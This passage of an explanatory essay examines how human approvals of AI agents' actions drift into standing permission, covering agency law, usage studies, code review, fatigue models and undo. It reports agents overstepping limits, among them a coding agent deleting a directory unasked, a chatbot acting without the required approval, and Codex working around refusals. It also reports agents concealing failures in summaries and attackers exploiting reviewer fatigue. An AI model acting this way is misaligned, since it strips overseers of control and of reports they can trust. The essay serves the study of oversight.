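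So an AI agent can't have actual authority in the legal sense, and its principal, strictly speaking, has nothing to ratify. In the text-message case that the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) describes, a court held that four companies couldn't have ratified a marketing firm's unlawful advertisement because the firm was not their legal agent and had not claimed to be. A program that says it is ordering oak for a workshop does claim to be an agent, but it still isn't a person.

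The user can still be bound if the AI agent is only a tool. Its order may count as the user's own act, and the user then can't argue, as they could with a legal agent, that it exceeded its authority. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human knew about the particular deal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot had given about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

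Legal scholars disagree more about how useful agency law is as a guide than about who should be responsible for AI agents' actions. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that AI agents should not become legal persons, however human they seem, and that people remain responsible for what the agents do. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify problems that AI agents share with human ones, such as knowing more than the principal and having discretion over how to do the work. He doubts that the usual remedies, including monitoring, will work as well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

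The rules about patterns may apply to AI agents better than ratification itself does, at least where an outsider is involved. Suppose the workshop replaces its buyer with an AI agent that has the same $5,000 limit, and then pays for three orders above that limit. The sawmill would have the same grounds for believing that the owner had dropped the limit, because its belief would rest on the owner's conduct. A court might reach the same result through estoppel, a rule that stops people from denying something they led others to rely on. Courts have not settled how far such arguments apply to AI agents.

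Actual authority is harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends on what a legal agent reasonably understood. An AI agent can still draw conclusions from past approvals, and they may be wrong, as when Anthropic's classifier mistook earlier approvals for consent to a dangerous action. The Restatement's test would be a sensible standard for such conclusions. If a developer has approved three deletions of generated files, an agent might reasonably conclude that the developer would accept a fourth, but not that it may delete files someone wrote by hand.

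When a coding agent works inside its user's own project, there is usually no outsider who could rely on the user's silence. If the checkout agent deletes another directory, a court is unlikely to ask whether the developer acquiesced in the first deletion. In such cases, whether past approvals give the agent more freedom depends on the people who choose its settings and on whether the software stores or learns permissions.

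## Whether approvals widen what AI agents may do

Past approvals can give an AI agent more freedom in three ways. A person may come to trust the agent, or simply get used to its requests, and loosen the settings. A program may save an approval as a rule that covers later actions. Or a program may use someone's past decisions to learn when it can stop asking. All three happen, but it is much harder to tell how often approvals are the cause and whether the extra freedom is warranted.

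### Trust and habit

The best measurements of how people change their settings come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

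Auto-approval grew gradually, as the drift and earned-trust views both predict. But approvals may not have caused all of the growth. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. The figures also cover only people who had signed up in the previous five months. Anyone who completed 750 sessions in that time was an unusually heavy user and may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start.

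The rise in interruptions favours the earned-trust view, since people who had stopped watching wouldn't interrupt. Some of it follows from auto-approve itself, though, because users who approve each action seldom need to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt a share *m* of turns in sessions with manual approval and a share *a* in auto-approved ones, and that only the mix of sessions changes with experience. If all sessions are equally long, then

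0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5% and 0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

which gives *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. It seems unlikely that users interrupt a fifth of all auto-approved turns and almost no others. Experienced users therefore probably became quicker to step in, or gave Claude work that needed more correction.

Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 that Claude classified, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

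Anthropic's data on its staff's use of Claude is better evidence of earned trust, because the company measured Claude's success as well as how often people intervened. Between August and December 2025, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The success rate is an imperfect measure, though, because it would probably count the checkout agent's session as a success too.

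People may also check less because checking becomes impractical. For agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step gets harder as the number of steps grows. If so, agents get the most freedom in the work that is hardest for people to follow, regardless of how well the agents have performed before.

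Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners to learn why people loosen their settings, which usage logs can't show. Eight hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, leaving 107 to answer the questions about it.

Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because the answers were self-reported. Almost as many, 31.8%, said they supervised an agent less after it had performed reliably. Habit and earned trust seem about equally common as reasons for relaxing oversight, and some people may have given both.

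People's accounts of their own attention were also somewhat inconsistent. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved by default. 52.3% checked the result after the agent had finished, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee who checked at the end said the outcome was what mattered.

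The survey also suggests that people decide whether to grant permission mainly by how much an action can affect. Most respondents were more willing to grant it in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when access had clear limits (81.3%). Fewer were more willing when they trusted the tool or its maker (57.0%). Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full control of the system (56.1%).

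These firm limits count against the strongest version of the drift argument. After forty good bug fixes, the checkout agent might get more freedom inside the project folder but no more access to the company's passwords. But the respondents were describing what they would do, and someone who has stopped reading requests may not notice when one crosses a limit.

### Saved rules

A saved rule turns one approval into standing permission, even if the user's opinion of the agent never changes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking. It created an email draft this way and, when asked why, said it had inferred permission from the request.

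Cursor reports that allowlists (lists of permitted commands) and sandboxing already cover many of its agents' commands, so its automatic reviewer has to judge only a small share of actions. The reviewer blocks about 4% of those, and only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer interrupt the user at all. A user who adds a command to an allowlist may therefore not have to think about it again for a long time.

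People readily grant this kind of permission when an interface offers it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people in the United States imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular pieces of their data to complete a task. They could allow or refuse sharing once, or tell the assistant to always or never share. 82.8% chose "always share" at least once. Participants took the stakes into account, choosing it on average for 55.6% of items in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance.

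Participants were less good at judging what data the assistant needed. Nearly all of them (97%) shared data that the task didn't require at least once. When they wrongly believed that an item was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time and told the assistant to always share it 30% of the time. Such a saved rule can repeat the mistake in every later task.

Users can also give agents more freedom out of annoyance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files. When a command fails inside a sandbox, many coding tools offer to run it again outside, and the paper found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. These users may just want the prompts to stop, without having any particular faith in the agent.

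In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to grant blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment that let participants write standing rules, in which they chose "ask" for most of the rules.

### Programs that learn when to ask

Some research systems infer permission from a pattern of decisions, so that users don't have to write rules at all. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, describe a coding agent that does this. Whenever it proposes an action, the program measures 13 features of that action. They include the size of the change, whether it affects security, how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions, and how confident the model says it is. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

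score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₃*x*₁₃))

The *x*s are the features and the *b*s are weights, which the program adjusts after each of the developer's decisions. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, an action that scored below 0.20 needed the developer's approval, one that scored between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary for the developer to inspect later, and one that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. As approvals raise the scores, actions that once needed prior approval are reviewed only afterwards, and may eventually only be mentioned in the session summary.

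For example, the program is less likely to ask about a minor file in future sessions after five approvals of changes to it, and more likely to ask about a file that other software depends on after three denials. Developers can also set rules that approvals cannot override, such as never writing to a certain folder.

Hedwig also stops asking developers to approve low-risk plans if they have approved at least 90% of past actions, taking this as a sign that they want fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts by one of Anthropic's counts, so a typical user would meet that threshold whether they were satisfied with the agent or had stopped reading the prompts.

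Salerno and colleagues' warning against treating repeated approval as a preference matters most here. Hedwig is partly protected against mistaking fatigue for trust because it also records how carefully the developer reviews changes and whether the tests pass. But in a small demonstration, an invented developer approved almost everything, and after 15 decisions the program gave much more weight to the model's own confidence as a reason to go ahead. Frequent approval could therefore lead the program to go ahead when the model is confident but wrong.

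Shukla and colleagues have tested Hedwig only on invented developers. In two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files, it consulted a cautious developer on six changes and a permissive one on four. A separate AI model judged that Hedwig should have consulted the cautious developer on four changes, all of which were among the six, and the permissive developer on none. On this evidence, Hedwig tends to ask too often. But the tasks were routine, and nobody has tracked its scores over months of real use.

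Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict which data people would agree to share, using each person's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it made only the predictions it was most confident about. Without any history, its accuracy was 66.9%. Seeing a person's decisions on one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8%, so a few choices can noticeably change what such a program permits.

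A prediction here counts as correct if it matches the person's choice, whether or not the choice was wise. If someone shares data too freely, a perfect predictor will do the same. This design is reasonable for matters of taste, such as whether an assistant may use someone's viewing history, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent's actions are sound.

### What happened to code review

Code review provides the largest record of people approving AI agents' finished work. A programmer or an agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and someone else normally reads it before merging it into the project. In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers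 there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were each submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the pull requests that people did review, the share that passed without a written comment rose from about 56% to 69%. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra work by approving about twice as many as before without comment.

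This pattern points more to reviewers running out of time than to their coming to trust AI. He and colleagues also compared pull requests the same author submitted in the same month. Those the company had labelled as written with AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and, after the target was announced, drew about 9% more comments. If a growing record of approvals had made reviewers relax about AI's work in particular, AI-written code should have received less attention. But by the end about 90% of pull requests involved AI, so the rest may have been unusual.

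Late in the study, the company also deliberately let some pull requests through without human approval, using AI review and automatic approval instead. It is hard to tell whether it did this because earlier approvals had gone well, because its reviewers were overloaded, or both.

People who hold the earned-trust view can point out that the share of pull requests undoing earlier changes fell slightly afterward, even as output doubled. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automatic reviewers may have caught problems that people used to catch, in which case oversight shifted from people to software without becoming much weaker.

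Proponents of the drift view can reply that a team undoes a change only after someone notices that it was bad, and that fewer people reading the code means fewer chances to notice. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and reveal little about whether the code will be easy to maintain. Such figures omit unsound changes that do no visible harm.

People seem to review AI-assisted work even less in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from over 2,000 projects. Of the merged pull requests that a person had made with an AI agent, 79% had received no comment or review from another person. The figure was 20% for those made without an agent.

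By contrast, when pull requests came from automated accounts with no human co-author, people commented on or reviewed over 98% of those that were merged, and projects accepted only 55.3% of all those submitted. Maintainers evidently hadn't given AI agents a general licence to contribute without scrutiny. When there was a human co-author, maintainers may have assumed that person had already checked the agent's work, which would be a mistake if the co-author expected the maintainers to check it.

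Newcomers who worked with AI got the least scrutiny. About 87% of their merged pull requests had no outside feedback, and merging took four hours on average. Without AI, newcomers' merged pull requests drew more reviews on average than those of established contributors. A good record can't explain the light scrutiny, because newcomers had no record in the project. Gao and colleagues suspect that the newcomers using AI mostly did easy tasks, but didn't compare the tasks. Some apparent newcomers may also have been regular contributors using another username.

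*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) draws on the same collection of AI-written pull requests but found that people took part in them about as often as in human-written ones from the same projects. Much of the human activity on the AI-written ones was steering the agent, such as telling it what to change. The two findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues left out comments from whoever had submitted the pull request and so may have missed people directing their own agents.

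The companies that build the most advanced models are also relying less on people reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the work, though they have a reason to stress this because they are arguing for audits of that understanding.

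None of these studies tracks whether a team's approvals led it to give an agent more freedom. They show that people check less as agents do more. Approval creep could produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of reviewers.

### How often people withdraw permission

No published study appears to have counted how often people take permission away from an AI agent. The number matters because it determines where permission stops growing. Suppose that each month a share *g* of the people who approve actions manually switch to auto-approve, and a share *w* of those who auto-approve switch back. The proportion using auto-approve then settles at

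*g* / (*g* + *w*)

If 4% of users on manual approval switch to auto-approve each month and 6% of those on auto-approve switch back, the share on auto-approve settles at 40%. If 4% switch and nobody switches back, everyone eventually ends up on auto-approve. Anthropic's figures show only the net change, so they can't distinguish these cases. A rise from 20 to 40 auto-approved sessions in every 100 could mean that users turned auto-approve on in 20 more sessions and never turned it off, or that they turned it on in 50 more and went back to manual approval in 30.

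Many proposed permission systems leave out a way to revoke permissions or make it difficult. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 designs and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those allowed changes only between sessions, which doesn't help a user whose agent is partway through a long task. Another two updated their rules from users' decisions to allow or deny actions but gave users no way to prevent or reverse the update.

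Commercial agents generally did better, except for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, the user couldn't revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, the only permanent remedies were to change the computer's settings, where possible, or uninstall the app. They tested the agent in spring 2026, and such products change quickly.

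Hedwig lets a developer revoke trust in one kind of change with a single command, though the developer has to remember to do it. After that, the program asks about all such changes, however many the developer has approved before.

The closest data on what would prompt people to reconsider come from Wu and colleagues. In five of the 20 questions, the imaginary assistant also asked for data it didn't need. On these mistaken requests, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% on the other requests, and 78.8% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0%. So visible mistakes seem to make people less willing to share data. But there were fewer mistaken requests, which left fewer chances to choose "always share". Participants were also withholding new permission, which is easier than finding and cancelling an old one.

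Some people do become stricter over time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees grew more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. The same person had refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session, after which Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. When a user denies a request, agents often look for another way to finish the task. The alternative may be harmless, but this person couldn't tell whether it was. Refusing or revoking one permission may therefore reduce an agent's freedom less than the user expects.

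### How a lenient record can earn more autonomy

Approval rates could lead an organisation to give more freedom to an unsuitable agent, or to give a suitable one more freedom in the wrong setting. In a hypothetical case, two teams use the same coding agent for the same kind of work. Of every 1,000 actions it takes, 50 are unsound, but only 5 of those do visible harm because most files are backed up.

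The first team's reviewer goes mainly by results, flagging 90% of the unsound actions that do harm and 10% of those that don't. The second team's reviewer examines what the agent did and flags 60% of unsound actions whatever the result. Neither flags any sound actions. On average, their records look like this:

| Per 1,000 actions | Goes by results | Examines conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful unsound actions flagged, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
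| Harmless unsound actions flagged, out of 45 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Total flags | 9 | 30 |
| **Approval rate** | **99.1%** | **97%** |
| Catch rate | 18% | 60% |

If the organisation gives an agent standing permission once its approval rate reaches 98%, only the first team's agent qualifies. Both teams use the same agent, but the second team's gets less autonomy because that team has the better reviewer.

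The threshold also means something different for each team. With no false alarms, an agent reaches an approval rate *T* only if the share of its actions that are unsound is no more than

(1 − *T*) / *c*

where *c* is the catch rate. For the second team, a 98% threshold keeps out any agent with more than about 3.3% unsound actions. For the first team, it would let through an agent with 11%.

Extra permission may do little damage if the agent keeps doing the same work. The first team's agent would still cause about 5 harms per 1,000 actions, which the team might reasonably accept in return for fewer interruptions. The risk grows if the permission also covers work where mistakes are harder to undo, such as work on folders of customer files with no copies. If half of the unsound actions there do harm, the agent will cause 25 harms per 1,000 actions instead of 5.

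If the first reviewer kept checking, they would flag about 22 or 23 of the 25 harmful actions and 2 or 3 of the harmless ones. The approval rate would eventually fall to 97.5%, below the threshold, but only after the harm had happened. If standing permission led the team to stop reviewing such actions, its last recorded approval rate would still be 99.1%.

Reviewers may also miss some of the harm. Zhong and colleagues looked at when the users in their reports noticed the damage or security hole. Where this was known, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware, mostly in cases where security researchers had shown how an attacker could quietly steal passwords or keys. Public reports include only problems that someone discovered, so the real share that goes unnoticed is probably higher.

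The outcome here depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the first reviewer also caught 60% of the harmless unsound actions, the team's approval rate would be about 96.9%, and its agent wouldn't qualify either. If the organisation limited standing permission to folders with copies, even the lenient reviewer's mistake would do little harm. Most of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were more willing to grant access when it had clear limits, so some teams might well set that limit on their own.

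## Whether approval beforehand works better

The checkout agent never asked before it deleted the directory. If it had, the developer could have saved the files by refusing, but would have had to judge the deletion without knowing how the fix would turn out. Each timing has advantages:

| | Approval beforehand | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer knows | The proposed action and perhaps the agent's reason for it | The action, its visible results and perhaps a full log |
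| Whether the reviewer can prevent harm | Yes, by refusing | No, but undoing the action may repair some of it |
| Attention | An interruption for each request | A longer review, at a time the reviewer chooses |
| Pressure to say yes | The agent is waiting and the task is unfinished | The work exists, and rejecting it means losing it |

Only prior approval can stop a harmful action, but it does so only if reviewers refuse.

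### How readily people approve in advance

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but in a later Anthropic test, 86% of testers failed to refuse a planted dangerous command. The testers had no outcome to judge by, so outcome bias can't explain their leniency.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and some evening tidying up. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven overreached, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

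Participants used one of three permission systems:

- In the first group, 34 people had to allow or deny every action.
- In the second, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the 44 participants.
- In the third, 35 people set rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

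| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The other two groups refused more overreaching actions than they approved, but still let through at least 40%.

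The 67% leaves out people who had chosen "never", because they got no requests, so it may partly reflect a more permissive group than average. But if we also count the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of overreaching actions went ahead in this group, still well above 40%. Yan can't say why, but setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, but the participants recruited before that showed a similar pattern.

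Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nobody had asked the assistant to phone the airport to confirm the flight, but nearly everyone approved the call, and many users would be glad of it. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Because no group reviewed the actions afterwards, we can't tell whether later review would have caught more.

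### What search warrants show about prior approval

American courts have long preferred prior approval for searches and arrests, partly because they distrust hindsight. In 1961, police in Cleveland arrested William Beck without a warrant and then found gambling slips in his sock. In *Beck v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the police had not shown that they had good enough grounds before the arrest, and finding the slips afterwards could not make up for that. The Court warned that justifying an arrest after the event was "too likely to be subtly influenced by the familiar shortcomings of hindsight judgment".

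A warrant also requires approval from someone independent. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in 1948 that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should weigh the evidence instead of the officer pursuing the suspect. A developer who approves their own agent's actions beforehand isn't neutral, because they want the task finished.

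Yet judges approve nearly all warrant applications too. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that judges eventually granted 98% of applications, and over 93% on first submission. The study covered more than 33,000 applications over three years, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026).

A high approval rate could mean that the police bring only strong cases because they know a judge will check, but the speed of review is harder to defend. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. After accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges probably didn't read many of the approved applications carefully or in full.

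Even a hurried judge provides some protection, because the police have to write down their reasons before they know what they will find. A later court can then check those reasons without relying on what the search turned up. An AI agent's request for permission could likewise record its reasons before it acts. If the checkout agent had to explain the deletion before running the tests, it couldn't use the passing tests as a justification.

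### How fatigue affects both kinds of review

Approval fatigue is a common explanation for why people approve so readily in advance. Requests are hard to answer properly. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the reviewer has to judge the step as an expert would, foresee its side effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has done so far. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and a permission request always shows the agent's choice first.

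Turan's model shows how this could make frequent requests dangerous. Suppose a reviewer can handle *C* requests before tiring. The chance that they catch a danger in request number *n* is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th request and is only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. When the system sent all 125 to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% it rated riskiest. With a reviewer who could handle 50 requests, 39% got through when the system sent everything and 22% at the best setting.

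An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the model, when a cautious system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action had a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless ones. When a system sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

These figures depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve. Yan's results don't fit a simple version of it, since the people who answered 18 requests refused more overreach than those who answered 10 or 11. But they spent only a couple of minutes deciding, which is probably too little time for anyone to tire.

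Later review doesn't prevent fatigue. A developer who opens forty finished tasks may be skimming by the tenth. But the developer can finish the next day, while an agent that needs permission first may sit idle until someone answers. Moving approval earlier could also make approval creep more likely, because people who are tired of answering can click "don't ask again" on the request itself.

Some agents now keep working while they wait. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions on minor matters but waits for an answer on consequential ones. This should reduce the pressure to approve quickly. But the model decides which matters are consequential, and the checkout agent might not have considered the directory consequential.

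### Checking partway through a task

Reviewers can also check an agent's work while it is still running. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both ways. If they found a mistake, they marked the first wrong step and the agent redid everything from there.

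Checking partway cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. Checking cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

The image-editing task, which had 12 steps of about 10 seconds each, shows why. If the agent makes a mistake in step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes about 110 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes about 30 seconds. But if the mistake comes in step 11, earlier checks take up time without reducing the two steps the agent has to redo.

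When users checked more often, each check took 38% less time because they had to examine only the latest steps instead of the whole history, so their work didn't increase in proportion to the number of checks. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checking partway through. In an earlier study with eight people, seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

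The advantage would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent. Zhou and colleagues put a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials and timed the checks for an agent that often fails. For example, they assumed that each of the eight shopping steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, which gives a 34% chance that all eight are. They also measured how long the task took, so their results can't show how much harm the checks would prevent.

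The checks came earlier, but they were still after-the-fact approvals, because participants reviewed steps the agent had already taken. In the checkout case, a check like this might have revealed the deletion before the agent did more work that relied on it, but the directory would already have been gone.

### What a reviewer can see afterwards

The case for approving actions afterward is that people often find it easier to judge a result than to predict one. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this "post-facto validation". They point out that code is notoriously hard to understand, so asking a user to approve it before it runs may achieve little. Someone who couldn't follow a script for renaming 500 photos could still see at a glance whether the photos had the right names.

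Patil and colleagues recommend approving actions after the fact only with safeguards. The user should be able to undo the agent's actions where possible. Otherwise, the system should limit the damage the agent can do, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. A user might accept the risk that an agent will send a pizza to the wrong address, but not want it to have access to their bank account.

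But the visible result may leave out what the reviewer most needs to know, as it did when an agent used one fruit fly to stand in for the whole group. The record of the work can show what is missing if someone reads it. In the example of the two presidential birthplaces that Passi and Singh cite, the agents' 90 messages contain 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Approving each step wouldn't help much, because the reviewer would still have to read the same words, in 90 parts. Someone reviewing the finished work could at least check the answer on a map.

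Many people will probably read the agent's summary instead, and the summary may be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents wrote reports that concealed failures. For example, if an agent couldn't find a file it needed and left this out of its summary, the reader might accept the work without knowing that part of it was never done.

Asking an agent why it did something doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since other research they cite found that agents' stated reasons may not reflect what drove their actions. Anthropic therefore designed its classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When the engineers included the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier was worse at recognising overreach.

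Prior approval also depends on the agent's account. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers sometimes assume an agent will follow its plan. Someone approving the plan in advance can't compare it with the commands the agent ran, as a later reviewer can.

### What undo can and cannot restore

If a user can fully reverse an action, there is little reason to make the agent wait for permission. Patil and colleagues suggest that a system could copy an email before deleting it, so the user can restore it. They acknowledge that a sent email can be unsent only for a short time.

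Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a stricter test. A user can restore exactly what was there before only if three things are true:

1. The system kept a complete record of the earlier state.
2. The user can put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

By this test, deleting a message from a group chat doesn't undo sending it if someone has already read it. The checkout deletion would pass if the version history held every file and nobody outside had relied on the change. It would fail the first condition if a colleague had edited some files by hand without saving the edits there.

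Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents can use into five classes of reversibility. Of these, 333 only read information. They put 115 of the other 203, or 57%, in the least reversible class. These ratings are a draft, and they don't show how often agents use each tool. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. But 67 of his other ratings put the tool in a less reversible class than the draft did, and only six put it in a more reversible one.

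Undoing an action can also do new damage. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased changes someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept the later changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but if the two edits overlapped, the program left the conflict unresolved. An action may therefore become harder to undo the longer a reviewer waits.

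Some systems can undo their agents' actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM works out a compensating action for each step in advance, and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS records its agents' actions so that a separate "Undo Agent" can reverse them. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 that offered any way to roll back a bad decision. Even fewer could reverse effects outside the system, such as payments.

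### When an agent should ask first

Reversibility matters most, but the choice also depends on how well reviewers judge at each point. Let *p* be the share of unsound actions that reviewers catch beforehand and *q* the share they catch afterwards. Let *r* be the share of the harm from a caught action that undo can still repair. If all unsound actions do equal harm, prior approval prevents a share *p* of it and later review repairs a share *qr*. Later review therefore reduces harm more only if

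*r* > *p* / *q*

Suppose reviewers catch 30% of unsound actions beforehand and 60% afterwards, because they can then see what happened. Later review does better if *r*, the share of the harm that can be undone, is more than half. For a deleted folder with a good backup, *r* might be 0.95, so later review would repair 57% of the harm, compared with the 30% that prior approval would prevent. For a confidential email sent to the wrong person, *r* might be 0.1, so later review would repair only 6%.

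If reviewers are no better at catching unsound actions afterwards than beforehand, later review can't reduce harm more than approval beforehand, because *r* can't be greater than 1. Later review could still be worth choosing for routine work because it interrupts people less. No study appears to have measured both *p* and *q* for the same AI agent's actions.

Current designs partly follow this logic. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because users can review the edits later through version control. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that a system save a snapshot before any destructive action, so that users can restore it after reviewing the action. The proposal would still require a person's approval before irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

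A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. If an agent's emails wait in an outbox for ten minutes, the user can cancel one without approving them all. Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that are already reversible, with a chance to cancel before the action runs or undo it afterwards. A delay helps only if someone is watching, so it wouldn't suit an agent that works overnight.

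Requiring approval only for actions that are hard to undo should also reduce requests, but perhaps not by much more than a cruder rule would. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless tasks in which agents had taken 8,761 actions. Their system would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task, compared with more than seven if every action had needed it. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required approval 1,895 times. Their system covered more of the harmful actions in a separate set of attacks, but only because it treated website visits as a possible way to leak data.

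Whether an action needs approval beforehand also depends on how much is at stake, not only on whether it can be reversed. A thank-you note can't be unsent, but nobody needs to approve every one. And an agent that takes a hospital's booking system offline for an hour may do serious harm even if someone can restore the system with one command.

In the checkout case, the agent could have looked for a copy of the directory to find out whether it needed approval before deleting it. If it found a complete copy, it could reasonably have gone ahead and let the developer review the deletion afterward, but otherwise it should have asked first.

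## Review designs that could stop approvals from becoming permission

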